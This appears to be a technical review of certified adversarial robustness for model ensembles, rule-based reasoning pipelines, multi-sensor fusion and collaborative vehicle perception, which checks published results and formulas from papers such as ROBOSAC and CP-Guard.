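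If the baseline averaged all 25 models, its score would fall as the attack ratio rose. At an attack ratio of 10%, 90% of the models are untouched, and without rules, attacks on the other 10% cannot affect them. The untouched models would keep their ordinary accuracy of 96.4%, so the baseline would be guaranteed a score of at least 86.7%. The score of 57% therefore suggests that the baseline includes only models under attack. The 2020 preprint describes the baseline as a single smoothed model and the published paper describes it as 25 smoothed models, but both report the same numbers.

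The baseline in effect measures how confident the models are. Without rules, an answer survives a perturbation of σ only if the model gives it a probability of at least 84%. For a perturbation of 2σ, the probability must be at least about 98%. About 57% of the answers meet the 84% threshold, and 23% meet the 98% threshold. Neither share depends on how many other models the attacker has reached.

The paper doesn't say which models the pipeline's scores cover, so the comparison with the baseline may not be fair. If the scores cover only the attacked models, as the baseline does, the comparison is fair, and the rules help an attacked model a lot as long as most of the others are intact. If they cover all 25 models, the comparison favors the pipeline, because most of its answers come from models that weren't attacked and the baseline includes no such models. Combining 96.4% for the untouched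 models with the reported score for the attacked ones gives an estimated baseline for all 25.

| Models attacked (σ = 0.12, C_I = 0.12) | Pipeline with rules | Reported baseline | Estimated baseline for all 25 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.5% | 57.2% | 92.5% |
| 20% | 80.8% | 57.2% | 88.5% |
| 30% | 75.1% | 57.1% | 84.6% |
| 50% | 62.4% | 57.1% | 76.7% |

On that reading, the models would have been safer without the rules at every attack ratio. The estimate is rough because the accuracy figures are in doubt, but it shows that a detail of the scoring can reverse the conclusion.

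The baseline's certified ratio also equals its certified robustness to four decimal places in all 24 settings, which would mean that it never gave a wrong answer with enough confidence to be certified. That would be surprising, because its models got between 3.6% and 6.3% of answers wrong without an attack. The two columns may contain the same measurement.

### How rules can spread an attack

Rules could lower a score because they let a corrupted model affect the answers of intact models. Suppose the gorilla model outputs 0.8 for a photograph of a gorilla and the orangutan model outputs 0.1. If the only rule is a strict one that an animal can't be both, the final probability of "gorilla" is 0.78. An attacker who perturbs the orangutan model's input by 2σ can raise its output to 0.76. The probability of "gorilla" then falls to 0.49, which changes the answer even though the attacker never touched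 the gorilla model. Without the rule, the probability would have stayed at 0.8.

The hierarchy rules can limit this kind of damage when they connect the answer to models the attacker has not attacked. Yang and colleagues tested each type of rule separately at σ = 0.12 and C_I = 0.12 and got these results.

| Rules | 10% attacked | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reported baseline) | 57.2% | 57.2% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
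| Exclusion only | 70.2% | 62.4% | 56.2% | 43.2% |
| Hierarchy only | 79.1% | 69.3% | 62.8% | 48.7% |
| Both | 88.5% | 80.8% | 75.1% | 62.4% |

With half the models attacked, pipelines with only one type of rule scored below the reported baseline in 11 of 12 cases across the noise levels and perturbations. Yang and colleagues conclude that incomplete knowledge can make a pipeline less robust. Pipelines with both types of rule beat those with either one alone in every setting, by about 9 points or more at σ = 0.12 and an attack ratio of 10%. This comparison is more trustworthy than the one with the baseline because it doesn't depend on how the baseline was scored.

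The paper attributes the decline at 50% to rules that allow many different answers. A photograph of a gorilla has one correct set of 25 answers, but the sets for an orangutan and a titi monkey satisfy the rules equally well. Once the attacked models support one of those other sets strongly enough, the rules start to favour the wrong answer.

### When every model is attacked

The financial-news test described earlier fixes the attack ratio at 100% and varies only the strength of the attack. Yang and colleagues used three versions of the language model BERT and 4,810 articles about nine companies, published between 2006 and 2013. If an attack makes the system read yesterday's price as lower than today's, but the article says the price fell, the rules expose the conflict.

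The rules raised the certified scores even when every model was attacked, because the attack could only lower each model's confidence in its leading answer. It did not produce wrong answers that were consistent with one another.

The later version by Yang and colleagues lets the attacker move any confidence up or down by the same amount, but it repeats the old results, which can't be right for this wider attack. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker could subtract 0.5 from the correct price's confidence and add 0.5 to a rival's, so the correct price would need a lead of more than 1 to be safe. Confidences run from 0 to 1, so without rules no article with a rival price could be certified. The 94.7% reported without rules at this limit must therefore be for the narrower attack.

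The same later version leaves the PrimateNet scores unchanged, so it settles none of the questions about them.

Yang and colleagues also attacked every model in a test of reading blurred and rotated words. One model recognised the word from a list of ten, five others each read one of its letters, and the rules linked words to letters. The table compares the best certified accuracy of the word model alone with that of the pipeline.

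| Perturbation | Word model alone | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 58.2% | 95.0% |
| 0.25 | 49.2% | 90.8% |
| 0.50 | 25.3% | 69.3% |
| 1.00 | 2.6% | 6.4% |

These gains are far larger than the one to five points on road signs. The word model was weak by itself, and each letter gave the reasoner separate evidence about the word. At the largest perturbation, the attack could change most of that evidence at once, and the gain almost disappeared.

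Rules that encoded no real knowledge added little to certified accuracy. For CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues invented ten attributes, assigned each at random to several classes and trained models to detect them. Across perturbation sizes from 0 to 2.0, the pipeline's certified accuracy ranged from 1.2 points below that of a single smoothed classifier to 2.3 points above it.

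## Can an attacker be assumed to reach only some of the models?

A change to an image reaches every model that reads it, so the attack ratios of 10% to 50% in the primate experiment can't be the share of models that an altered photograph reaches. They could represent an attacker who can reach only some models' inputs, or a change that reaches every model but causes errors in only a few.

### Do attacks carry over from one model to another?

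An attack transfers if it was designed for one model and also fools another. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, study transfer within a Rashomon set, which is a collection of models that perform the same task about equally well. Suppose an attack makes model A wrong on a share L_A of the inputs and model B wrong on a share L_B. If the two models disagree on a share H of the attacked inputs, then

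$$|L_A-L_B|\le H$$

If an attack makes model A wrong on 90% of the attacked inputs and model B agrees with A on 95% of those inputs, B must be wrong on at least 85% of them. B can be right where A is wrong only if the two disagree, and their agreement on ordinary inputs doesn't determine how often they disagree on attacked ones.

For linear models, which add up weighted inputs, Hsu and colleagues calculate exactly how much an attack on A transfers to B. The perturbation that most damages A points along A's weights. If it has L2 size η and B's weights have length 1, it lowers B's score for the right answer by η cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two sets of weights. At 0° the attack transfers in full, at 60° it has half the effect, and at 90° it has none.

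Hsu and colleagues also attacked the best decision tree for each of six tables of personal and financial records, then tested other, nearly as accurate trees on the altered data. Trees that differed more from the attacked one tended to be more accurate on that data, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the six tables.

Attacks can transfer substantially between image networks even when the training is meant to prevent it. In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) built ensembles of five networks, trained each network with a different amount of noise, and attacked one at a time. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 0.03, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time across the ensemble, compared with 60% for an earlier ensemble method.

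An attacker who knows all five networks can search for a perturbation that fools the combined system, without relying on transfer. Hsu and colleagues argue that attacking several varied models at once takes a lot of computation and that a perturbation that fools them all may not exist. Their argument is a reason to expect fewer successful attacks, but it doesn't set a limit on how many models one perturbation can fool.

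### Where a share is realistic

The assumption that an attacker can reach only some of the models is easiest to justify when the models have separate inputs or separate owners. For example, tampering with data from a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, doesn't change the camera image. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) assume that several sources usually don't fail at once, particularly if the physical sensors are not coupled, but they don't measure this.

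| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can corrupt | Is a share realistic? |
|---|---|---|
| The scene in front of the camera | Every model that reads the camera | Only if other models use sensors that the change does not affect |
| One sensor's data stream | Every model that reads that sensor | Yes, if there are other sensors |
| One supplier's software | Every model from that supplier | Yes, if there are several suppliers |
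| One communication channel | Every output sent over it | Yes, if other models use other channels |
| A pretrained network that all the models build on | Every model | No |
| The computer that runs the reasoner | The final answer | No |

The share also has to be a share of things that can fail separately. Suppose a car has ten models that read the camera, three the LiDAR and two the radar. An attacker who takes over the camera's data stream controls one of the three sensors but ten of the 15 models, which is enough to decide a vote among the models. If the models for each sensor first vote among themselves, and their three results then go to a second vote, the attacker controls only one of those three votes.

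In Dhasade and colleagues' system, different parties own the models, so a limit on the number of corrupted parties is plausible as long as nobody alters the shared query.

### Deriving the share from certified radii

For models that read the same image, the defender can calculate the share instead of assuming it. Randomized smoothing gives each model a certified radius Rᵢ on each image, and no perturbation smaller than Rᵢ can change that model's label. A perturbation of size r can therefore change at most

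$$f(r)=\text{the number of models with } R_i\le r$$

Suppose five models all answer "stop sign", with radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The vote is unanimous, so by the vote-margin rule it survives two changed votes.

| Size of perturbation | Models that could change | Attack ratio | Worst possible vote | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 5 to 0 | Yes |
| 0.1 to just below 0.2 | 1 | 20% | 4 to 1 | Yes |
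| 0.2 to just below 0.4 | 2 | 40% | 3 to 2 | Yes |
| 0.4 to just below 0.6 | 3 | 60% | 2 to 3 | No |
| 0.6 to just below 0.9 | 4 | 80% | 1 to 4 | No |
| 0.9 or more | 5 | 100% | 0 to 5 | No |

The vote is safe against every perturbation smaller than 0.4, the median of the five radii. For any odd number of models that agree, the vote is likewise safe against perturbations smaller than the median radius. Increasing the weakest model's radius from 0.1 to 0.3 would not help, because the third-smallest radius would still be 0.4.

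This calculation gives the attack set as well as its size. At r = 0.3, only the outputs of the two models with the smallest radii can change, so we don't need to check all ten pairs. The attack set varies from image to image because the radii vary.

If the models disagree, the certificate can be larger when it takes into account which models vote for which answer. Suppose that the model with radius 0.2 answers "no entry" before any attack. The 4-to-1 margin survives one changed vote, so the simple count certifies the answer only below 0.2. But an attacker gains nothing by changing that model's vote, because it already goes to the runner-up. The attacker has to change two of the four votes for "stop sign", and the second-smallest radius among those four models is 0.4. The certificate therefore again covers attacks below 0.4.

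The count is pessimistic because it assumes that one perturbation can fool the weakest models all at once. Suppose that each model has a flat decision boundary and that the three weakest models' boundaries lie in directions at right angles to one another. To cross all three, the attacker needs a perturbation of size

$$\sqrt{0.1^2+0.2^2+0.4^2}\approx 0.46$$

If all five models had a radius of 0.4 and their directions were at right angles to each other, fooling three of them would take a perturbation of about 0.69. If the directions were the same, it would take 0.4. Counting radii gives 0.4 in both cases, so it doesn't account for some models being harder to fool together.

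Because the five radii are estimates, the defender also has to divide the allowed sampling error among them, as in the road-sign pipeline.

The method works only when the reasoner receives labels. A perturbation too small to change a model's label can still change the probability the model outputs, so a reasoner that uses probabilities needs an output range for every model that takes the image as input.

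### An attack on one source out of three

It is reasonable to assume that an attacker can reach only some of the models when they use separate sensors, but a system can still fail when only one sensor is attacked. Yang, Lin and colleagues tested fusion networks, which combine data from several sources inside one neural network. On KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, the networks used a camera image, a depth map from LiDAR and a depth map computed from a pair of camera views. The attacker could change each value in one source by up to 16/256 of its range.

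The table shows average precision for detecting cars, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses cars or reports false ones.

| Source under attack | Joined features | Averaged outputs | With the defence | Trained without the attacked source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 93.6 | 90.6 | not applicable |
| Camera image | 14.3 | 12.6 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| LiDAR depth map | 1.6 | 3.2 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
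| Stereo depth map | 3.6 | 3.1 | 89.8 | 92.8 |

In the undefended networks, one corrupted source overrode two clean ones. The averaging network probably failed because it averaged raw outputs instead of probabilities, so one source could outweigh the other two.

The defence by Yang, Lin and colleagues adds a small network that compares the three sources and estimates which, if any, is inconsistent with the others. The system combines the data in four ways, once with all three sources and once with each source left out. It weights the four results by the small network's estimates, so a source that looks corrupted has little influence. During training, the researchers attacked the whole defended system and taught it to identify the attacked source.

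On KITTI, the small network identified the attacked source at least 93.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On videos of people working in kitchens, the rate was between 73% and 89%. Yang, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap between the sources. The KITTI sources largely repeat one another, so a false one is easy to spot. In the kitchen videos, sound and motion carry different information, so they may not match even without an attack. With the defence, the system named 31.4% of kitchen actions correctly when no source was attacked, and between 16.8% and 22.1% when one was. Without the defence, every attack reduced accuracy to zero.

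The attacker in these tests knew the defence in full, but each attack searched for only ten steps. A longer search might do more damage, so these scores are not certificates.

The choice of sources also weakens the assumption that an attacker can reach only one of the three. The stereo depth map comes from camera views, so a sticker on a car could corrupt both the map and the camera image. The motion data in the kitchen videos describes movement between frames, so it also depends on the picture. In both tests, an attacker who changed the scene could affect two of the three sources, and the defence has no option to leave out both. Yang, Lin and colleagues restrict their claims to digital attacks on a single source and leave physical attacks to future work.

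With only two sensors, disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that detectors combining a camera and a LiDAR were usually more robust to an attack on one sensor than a detector that used that sensor alone. Yang, Lin and colleagues found almost no such advantage in their undefended networks for driving scenes and kitchen actions. Adding a sensor therefore does not reliably add robustness, though the two studies used different networks and attacks.

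Wang, Wu and colleagues also found that training against attacks on one sensor could make a detector more vulnerable to attacks on the other. In one design, training against attacks on the whole camera image lowered the score on unaltered data from 0.361 to 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training against attacks on both sensors together avoided some of these problems but improved robustness only slightly.

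### Objects that affect camera and LiDAR together

A physical object can corrupt both sensors in a camera-LiDAR system without any access to their data streams, because its shape determines both how it looks to the camera and where the LiDAR's laser pulses hit it. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies as disproving the idea that fusion is safe because an attack won't work on several sensors at once. One is *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao and colleagues, 2021), and the other is a 2022 study of attacks on camera-LiDAR systems.

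Huang and colleagues certify systems against changes to the scene that alter both inputs. They consider a car ahead that turns by up to 30° in either direction, or that appears anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away. A turn of 30° changes far too many pixels for ordinary smoothing to cover, so they divide the range of angles into 0.1° steps and use smoothing only to cover the gaps between steps.

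At each step, they add noise to the image and to the LiDAR points, run the detector 1,000 times and record its confidence that there is a car. The system's output is the median confidence. For an angle between two steps, let M_x be the largest possible change in the image from the nearest step, and M_p the largest change in the LiDAR points. If the noise levels are σ_x and σ_p, the median confidence at that angle can't fall below the lowest value, across all steps, of the percentile

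$$\underline{q}=\Phi\left(-\sqrt{(M_x/\sigma_x)^2+(M_p/\sigma_p)^2}\right)$$

If each input changes by half its noise level, the square root is about 0.71 and the percentile is the 24th. The detector is then certified if, at every step, at least 76% of the noisy runs give a confidence above the required threshold. Because the square root combines the changes to both sensors, the proof does not assume which one is under attack. It does assume that, if the gaps between steps are small enough, the inputs change most at the ends of each gap. Huang and colleagues checked this by experiment but did not prove it.

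The tests covered four detectors, with 62 simulated scenes for each type of change. A "certified box" is a predicted box that always overlaps the true one by at least half of their combined volume.

| Detector | Sensors | Certified detection, turn up to 30° | Certified box, turn up to 30° | Certified detection, 10–15 m | Certified box, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
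| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only CLOCs had any certified boxes over the full ranges. FocalsConv uses the same two sensors as CLOCs. Its certified detection was perfect for turns but zero for changes in distance, where the camera-only detector did better. The way a system combines its sensors can therefore matter more than the number of sensors. Huang and colleagues suggest that FocalsConv may depend heavily on image features.

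*MMCert* (2024) covers an attacker who changes parts of both inputs. Its certificate holds if the attacker changes no more than a set number of elements in each input, such as pixels in a camera image or depth map, regardless of how much each element changes. The system runs the same model on many random samples of the two inputs and combines the predictions.

A simplified version with a plain vote shows why this works. Suppose the image and the depth map have 10,000 pixels each, every sample keeps 50 pixels from each, and the attacker changes 20 pixels in each. A sample avoids all the changed pixels in the image about 90% of the time, and in both inputs about 82% of the time. The attack can therefore affect about 18% of the votes, and the leading answer is safe if it leads by more than 36 percentage points. The samples act as the separate models, and the limit on changed pixels determines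 the attack ratio. In tests on road segmentation and emotion recognition, *MMCert* outperformed an existing single-input defence that MMCert's developers had extended to several inputs.

### Independent and correlated errors

Some arguments for using many models replace a limit on the attacker with an assumption about statistics. They assume that an attack may fool any of the models, but that it rarely fools most of them on the same input. Hsu and colleagues prove two bounds of this kind for a majority vote among k models, where k is odd. Both assume that the attack fools each model on at most a share p of inputs, with p below one half. If the models' errors are independent, then

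$$\Pr[\text{the vote is wrong}]\le\left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^k$$

If the correlation between any two models' errors is at most ρ, then

$$\Pr[\text{the vote is wrong}]\le\frac{v}{v+\left(\tfrac12-p\right)^2},\qquad\text{where}\quad v=p(1-p)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

The table gives both bounds for an attack that fools each model on 20% of inputs.

| Correlation between errors | 5 models | 25 models | 101 models |
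|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33% | 0.4% | below 0.0001% |
| At most 0.1 | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| At most 0.3 | 44% | 37% | 35% |
| At most 0.5 | 52% | 48% | 47% |

When the models' errors are independent, each added model shrinks the bound by the same factor, so it soon becomes tiny. But the bound never falls below 15% if the errors have a correlation of 0.1, however many models vote.

Part of this difference arises because the second bound is loose. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound when the correlation is high. If the attack fools each of 25 models on 20% of inputs, it fools an average of five models per input. A wrong vote requires at least 13 fooled models, so the vote can be wrong on at most 5/13 of inputs, or about 38%, whatever the correlation.

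An attack could reach that figure by fooling exactly 13 models on some inputs and none on the rest. The vote would then be wrong almost twice as often as any single model. The correlation between errors would be only about 0.38, so even moderate correlation can make a vote less accurate than its members.

Neither bound certifies the prediction for a particular image, because both describe an average over random inputs. They also hold only if p and ρ are accurate for the attack the system faces. A defender can measure the correlation under known attacks, but an attacker could design a new one that makes the models fail together.

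For road-sign pipelines with rules, Gürel and colleagues make their independence assumption separately for clean and attacked inputs, and the pipeline gets no indication of which kind it has received. They also assume that the main model is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the sign is a stop sign.

Each of the other models has a truth rate and a false rate. For a word detector, the truth rate is how often it finds "STOP" on stop signs, and the false rate is how often it finds the word on other signs. For an octagon detector, the truth rate is how often it reports no octagon when there is no stop sign, and the false rate is how often it misses the octagon on a stop sign. Gürel and colleagues use these rates to derive conditions under which the pipeline is more accurate than the main model alone. They measure accuracy as a weighted average over clean and attacked inputs, so this result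 is not a certificate either.

Weak pieces of evidence quickly add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose that, under attack, a word detector finds "STOP" on 80% of stop signs and 10% of other signs. A detection then multiplies the odds of a stop sign by eight. If a second, independent detector with the same rates also finds the word, the combined factor is 64. If the second detector always gives the same answer as the first, the correct factor is still eight. A reasoner that assumes independence would use 64 in both cases, so an attack that fools both detectors would leave it very confident in a wrong answer.

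Gürel and colleagues assume that models err independently within clean inputs and within attacked inputs, which is more realistic than assuming independence over all inputs. Suppose that 10% of inputs are attacked, and that each of two models is wrong on 2% of clean inputs and 50% of attacked ones. Under their assumption, both models are wrong on 2.5% of all inputs, about five times the rate under independence over all inputs. But the assumption doesn't allow for an attacker who makes both models fail on the same half of the attacked inputs, which would double the rate to 5%.

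### Certifying the ensemble as one model

Sadig and colleagues apply randomized smoothing to the whole ensemble, as CARE does for a pipeline with rules. They treat the five networks and the rule that combines them as one classifier, so they need neither the assumed share of attacked models nor the assumption about correlation.

For each noisy copy of the image, the procedure takes a weighted average of the five networks' probabilities and records the winning label. If P_A is a cautious lower estimate of how often the most common label wins, the certified radius is

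$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(P_A)-\Phi^{-1}(1-P_A)\right)=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(P_A)$$

With σ = 0.5 and P_A = 0.95, the radius is 0.82. The smoothed ensemble's answer stays the same under any smaller perturbation, whether it fools one network or all five. If the networks tend to fail on different noisy copies, the ensemble gives the right label on more of the copies and the radius grows. This certificate therefore benefits from diversity among the networks, unlike one that counts their separate radii.

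The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is for the version of CEAR that gives more weight to networks with higher certified accuracy.

| Method | σ = 0.5, size 0.5 | σ = 0.5, size 1.0 | σ = 1.0, size 1.0 | σ = 1.0, size 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One smoothed network | 38% | 15% | 11% | 6% |
| Earlier weighted ensemble | 44% | 20% | 16% | 9% |
| CEAR | 44% | 23% | 20% | 15% |

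At σ = 0.5, most of the improvement comes from using an ensemble at all, and CEAR adds at most three points to the earlier method. Its advantage is larger with more noise. Computing time is roughly proportional to the number of networks. Sadig and colleagues report 162 seconds for an ensemble to process 10,000 images, compared with 33 seconds for one network.

This certificate covers changes to the shared image, but not a hijacked network, whose output does not depend on the image. For a plain vote, a small change to the procedure would cover both, although Sadig and colleagues do not test it. The defender would count only the noisy copies on which "stop sign" wins by more than 2f votes, rather than all those on which it wins. With five models and f = 1, "stop sign" would need at least four votes.

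Suppose at least four of the five models vote "stop sign" on at least 95% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5. After any perturbation smaller than 0.82, at least four still do so on more than half of the copies, and on those copies one hijacked model cannot change the winner. The answer is therefore safe against a perturbed image and a hijacked model at the same time. But the defender can no longer count copies on which "stop sign" wins only three votes to two, so the certified radius will usually be smaller.

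## What changes when the models belong to other vehicles or robots?

In collaborative perception, vehicles or robots exchange sensor information so that each can detect objects its own sensors miss, such as a car hidden behind a truck. The sensing models run on different machines, which makes it more realistic to assume that an attacker controls only some of them. But the receiving vehicle can't inspect the software on the other machines, and many of their reports concern places outside its own sensors' view.

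One machine can also pose as several. In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026), eight robots had to agree on a common heading. Three were malicious, and each also used two false identities, so attackers made up nine of the 14 apparent members. Unless the network can verify who sends each message, the attack ratio has to be based on identities rather than machines.

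Vehicles can share raw sensor data, detections (boxes around objects) or feature maps, which are grids of numbers that a neural network computes from the sensor data before producing detections. A vehicle that receives feature maps merges them with its own, for instance by averaging, and a final network turns the result into detections. People can't read a feature map, so they are unlikely to notice a harmful change to one.

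### Sampling teammates until the results agree

Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, proposed a defence called ROBOSAC, which works as follows:

1. The vehicle detects objects from its own data alone.
2. It draws s teammates at random and merges their feature maps with its own.
3. If the merged detections are close enough to its own, it accepts them.
4. Otherwise it draws again. After N failed draws, it uses only its own detections.

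The method assumes that honest teammates will change the vehicle's detections only moderately and that attacks will change them noticeably more. The attacks that Li and colleagues studied produce many false detections.

Let η be the attack ratio among the teammates, not counting the vehicle itself. A teammate is honest with probability 1 − η, so Li and colleagues take the chance that a group of s contains no attacker to be (1 − η)ˢ. The chance of at least one clean group in N draws is then

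$$p=1-\left[1-(1-\eta)^s\right]^N$$

Solving for N gives the number of draws needed for a chosen p, and solving for s gives the largest group a vehicle can look for with a fixed number of draws:

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left[1-(1-\eta)^s\right]}\right\rceil,\qquad s=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln\left[1-(1-p)^{1/N}\right]}{\ln(1-\eta)}\right\rfloor$$

For p = 99% and η = 20%, a group of three takes seven draws.

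Li and colleagues tested ROBOSAC on simulated LiDAR data from six vehicles at an intersection, so each vehicle had five teammates. The table shows average precision when one of the five is an attacker and groups have three members.

| What the vehicle uses | Average precision | Frames in which it found a clean group |
|---|---|---|
| All five messages, one of them malicious | 39.7 | not applicable |
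| Its own data only | 63.5 | not applicable |
| ROBOSAC, 1 draw | 69.8 | 45% |
| ROBOSAC, 3 draws | 74.8 | 77% |
| ROBOSAC, 5 draws | 76.6 | 96% |
| ROBOSAC, 7 draws | 77.3 | 100% |
| Three honest teammates | 78.0 | not applicable |
| Five honest teammates | 81.3 | not applicable |

A vehicle that trusted all its teammates did much worse than one that used only its own perception. With seven random draws of teammates, ROBOSAC came within a point of the best score possible with three teammates.

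### Why the formula fails in small teams

The formula treats the choices within a group as independent, as if the vehicle could pick the same teammate twice. In fact it draws teammates without replacement. If f of S teammates are attackers, the chance of a clean group is

$$\frac{\binom{S-f}{s}}{\binom{S}{s}}$$

If one of five teammates is an attacker, only one of the five possible groups of four excludes the attacker. A random draw has a 20% chance of picking that group, but the formula gives 41%, so it underestimates how many draws the vehicle needs. For a 99% chance of success, the formula gives nine draws, but the vehicle needs 21.

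Li and colleagues' measurements fit the exact calculation. In this setting, the vehicle needed 4.89 draws on average, close to the 5.0 expected if each draw has a 20% chance of success. A 41% chance would give an average of 2.4. The table covers the largest clean group for each number of attackers.

| Attackers among five | Group size | Clean chance, formula | Clean chance, exact | Draws allowed by the formula | Success within that limit, exact | Success, measured |
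|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 41% | 20% | 9 | 87% | 89% |
| 2 | 3 | 22% | 10% | 19 | 86% | 86% |
| 3 | 2 | 16% | 10% | 27 | 94% | 97% |
| 4 | 1 | 20% | 20% | 21 | 99% | 100% |

The formula is correct for groups of one, where replacement makes no difference. For larger groups, it overestimates the chance of a clean group if the team contains an attacker, though the error shrinks as the team grows. With 20 attackers among 100 teammates, the exact chance of a clean group of four is 40%.

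In a small team, the formula can give a group size that makes it impossible to exclude the attacker. With η = 20% and 12 draws, the group size is five, so a vehicle with five teammates would merge all of them, including the attacker, on every draw.

Random draws are unnecessary in a team this small, because testing each of the five groups of four once is certain to include the clean group. Li and colleagues report that each merged detection takes 27 milliseconds and that new data arrives every 200 milliseconds. Five tests take 135 milliseconds and finish before the next frame, but 21 tests take 567 milliseconds, and two more frames arrive in that time.

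A vehicle that keeps the same teammates can spread the work of finding attackers over many frames, because it can ignore known attackers in later ones. In the tests, the system ran at 36.8 frames per second with a fixed team and 14.2 with a changing team.

### Estimating an unknown attack ratio

A vehicle that meets unfamiliar vehicles at an intersection won't know η. Li and colleagues estimate it by first merging all five teammates' messages. If the result disagrees with the vehicle's own detections, the procedure tries a random group of four, then three, two and one. If the result from a group of three agrees, at least three teammates are honest, but the draws may have missed an honest group of four. The procedure therefore keeps trying larger groups until it has used all the draws the formula allows.

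The estimated ratio averaged 22% over ten runs when the true ratio was 20%, and 42% over ten runs when it was 40%. These averages are consistent with one wrong run in ten. The flawed formula can explain them, because it stops the search too early and misses the only clean group in 13% to 14% of runs.

The search is also slow when there are many attackers. If all five teammates are malicious, it takes 77 tests, while testing each teammate alone would take five. The 77 is the sum of the limits for the five group sizes (1 + 9 + 19 + 27 + 21). Only 31 different groups are possible, so most of these tests repeat earlier ones.

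### Splitting the team

*CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) does not need an attack ratio. Its method splits the teammates into two random halves and tests each half against the vehicle's own result. If a half passes, the vehicle accepts every teammate in it. If a half fails, the method splits it again and repeats the test until it has isolated every attacker or found enough honest teammates.

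The table compares the average number of tests with five teammates. The last column is a direct count.

| Attackers among five | ROBOSAC, ratio known | ROBOSAC, estimating the ratio | CP-Guard | One teammate at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 37.9 | 7.6 | 5 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 59.0 | 8.0 | 5 |

Both research groups reject testing teammates one at a time because the number of tests grows with the size of the team. For five teammates, though, it takes the fewest tests of any method that doesn't need the ratio, except when there is only one attacker. It could miss two attackers whose messages do harm only in combination, so the vehicle should also test the teammates that pass as a group.

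Splitting saves more tests when the team is large and has few attackers. Among 100 teammates, it finds a single attacker in at most 14 tests. With ten attackers it may need up to 90 tests, which removes most of the saving.

The published averages for CP-Guard match what a flawless test would produce, so they measure how efficient the splitting is. The accuracy of the test needs separate evidence.

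That evidence comes from a task in which the vehicle labels each part of a map of its surroundings as road, building, vehicle and so on. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes. The vehicle scored 37.1 with its own sensors alone and 40.5 with honest teammates, a gain of only 3.4 points. Under three attacks, it scored between 38.0 and 39.3 with CP-Guard and between 14.3 and 29.8 without a defence. The worst attack therefore left the undefended vehicle almost 23 points below its score with its own sensors alone.

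*CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to object detection. On the same simulated data as ROBOSAC, its average precision under attack was 80.4, compared with 77.9 for ROBOSAC and 81.8 with five honest teammates. Some of the gain over ROBOSAC may come from using one more teammate, because the ROBOSAC figure is for groups of three, although four teammates were honest. Under a different attack, the gap was larger, at 80.2 to 74.5.

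On DAIR-V2X, a dataset recorded on real roads, CP-uniGuard scored 58.3 under attack and ROBOSAC 42.2, compared with 59.4 with no attack. Hu and colleagues don't report a score for the vehicle's own sensors alone on this dataset, so their results don't show whether collaboration under attack was better than relying on those sensors.

### The agreement test has no proof behind it

The chance of drawing a clean group can be calculated by counting, and the result holds for any attack. Whether the vehicle recognises a contaminated group depends on an agreement threshold, which researchers choose by experiment. These papers contain no proof that a message that passes this check is harmless.

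CP-Guard's results depend heavily on the threshold that a group's agreement score must exceed to pass. The best threshold in the tests was 0.08. At 0.02, the attacker passed and the map score fell to 26.0, below the 37.1 that the vehicle achieved with its own sensors alone. At 0.15, the vehicle rejected honest teammates and scored 37.5, so collaboration had almost no benefit. Hu and colleagues tuned the threshold on one known attack, and the best value could be different for a new attack.

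Repeated sampling also makes missed attackers more dangerous. Suppose the test always accepts clean groups and misses 5% of contaminated ones, independently on each draw. With one attacker among five teammates and groups of four, 20% of draws are clean and accepted and 4% are contaminated and accepted, so one accepted group in six contains the attacker. If the attacker can pass the test every time, the vehicle accepts its first draw, which is contaminated 80% of the time.

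In the CP-uniGuard paper, Hu and colleagues bound the chance of a wrong classification. If a is the rate of false alarms, b the rate of missed attacks, f the number of attackers and n the number of agents, the bound is

$$\Pr[\text{error}]\le(a+b)\,f\,\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$$

They state that with a + b below 1%, ten attackers and up to 100 agents, the error stays below about 2%. But the formula gives 0.01 × 10 × 7, or 70%. To guarantee 2%, a + b would have to be about 0.03%, far below the 5% they give as the practical limit for each rate.

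CP-uniGuard also adjusts its threshold while running. It stores recent scores in two lists, one for groups that passed and one for groups that failed. It takes a high percentile of the passing scores and a low percentile of the failing ones, and moves the threshold towards their midpoint. In tests, the threshold settled near 0.4 from different starting values.

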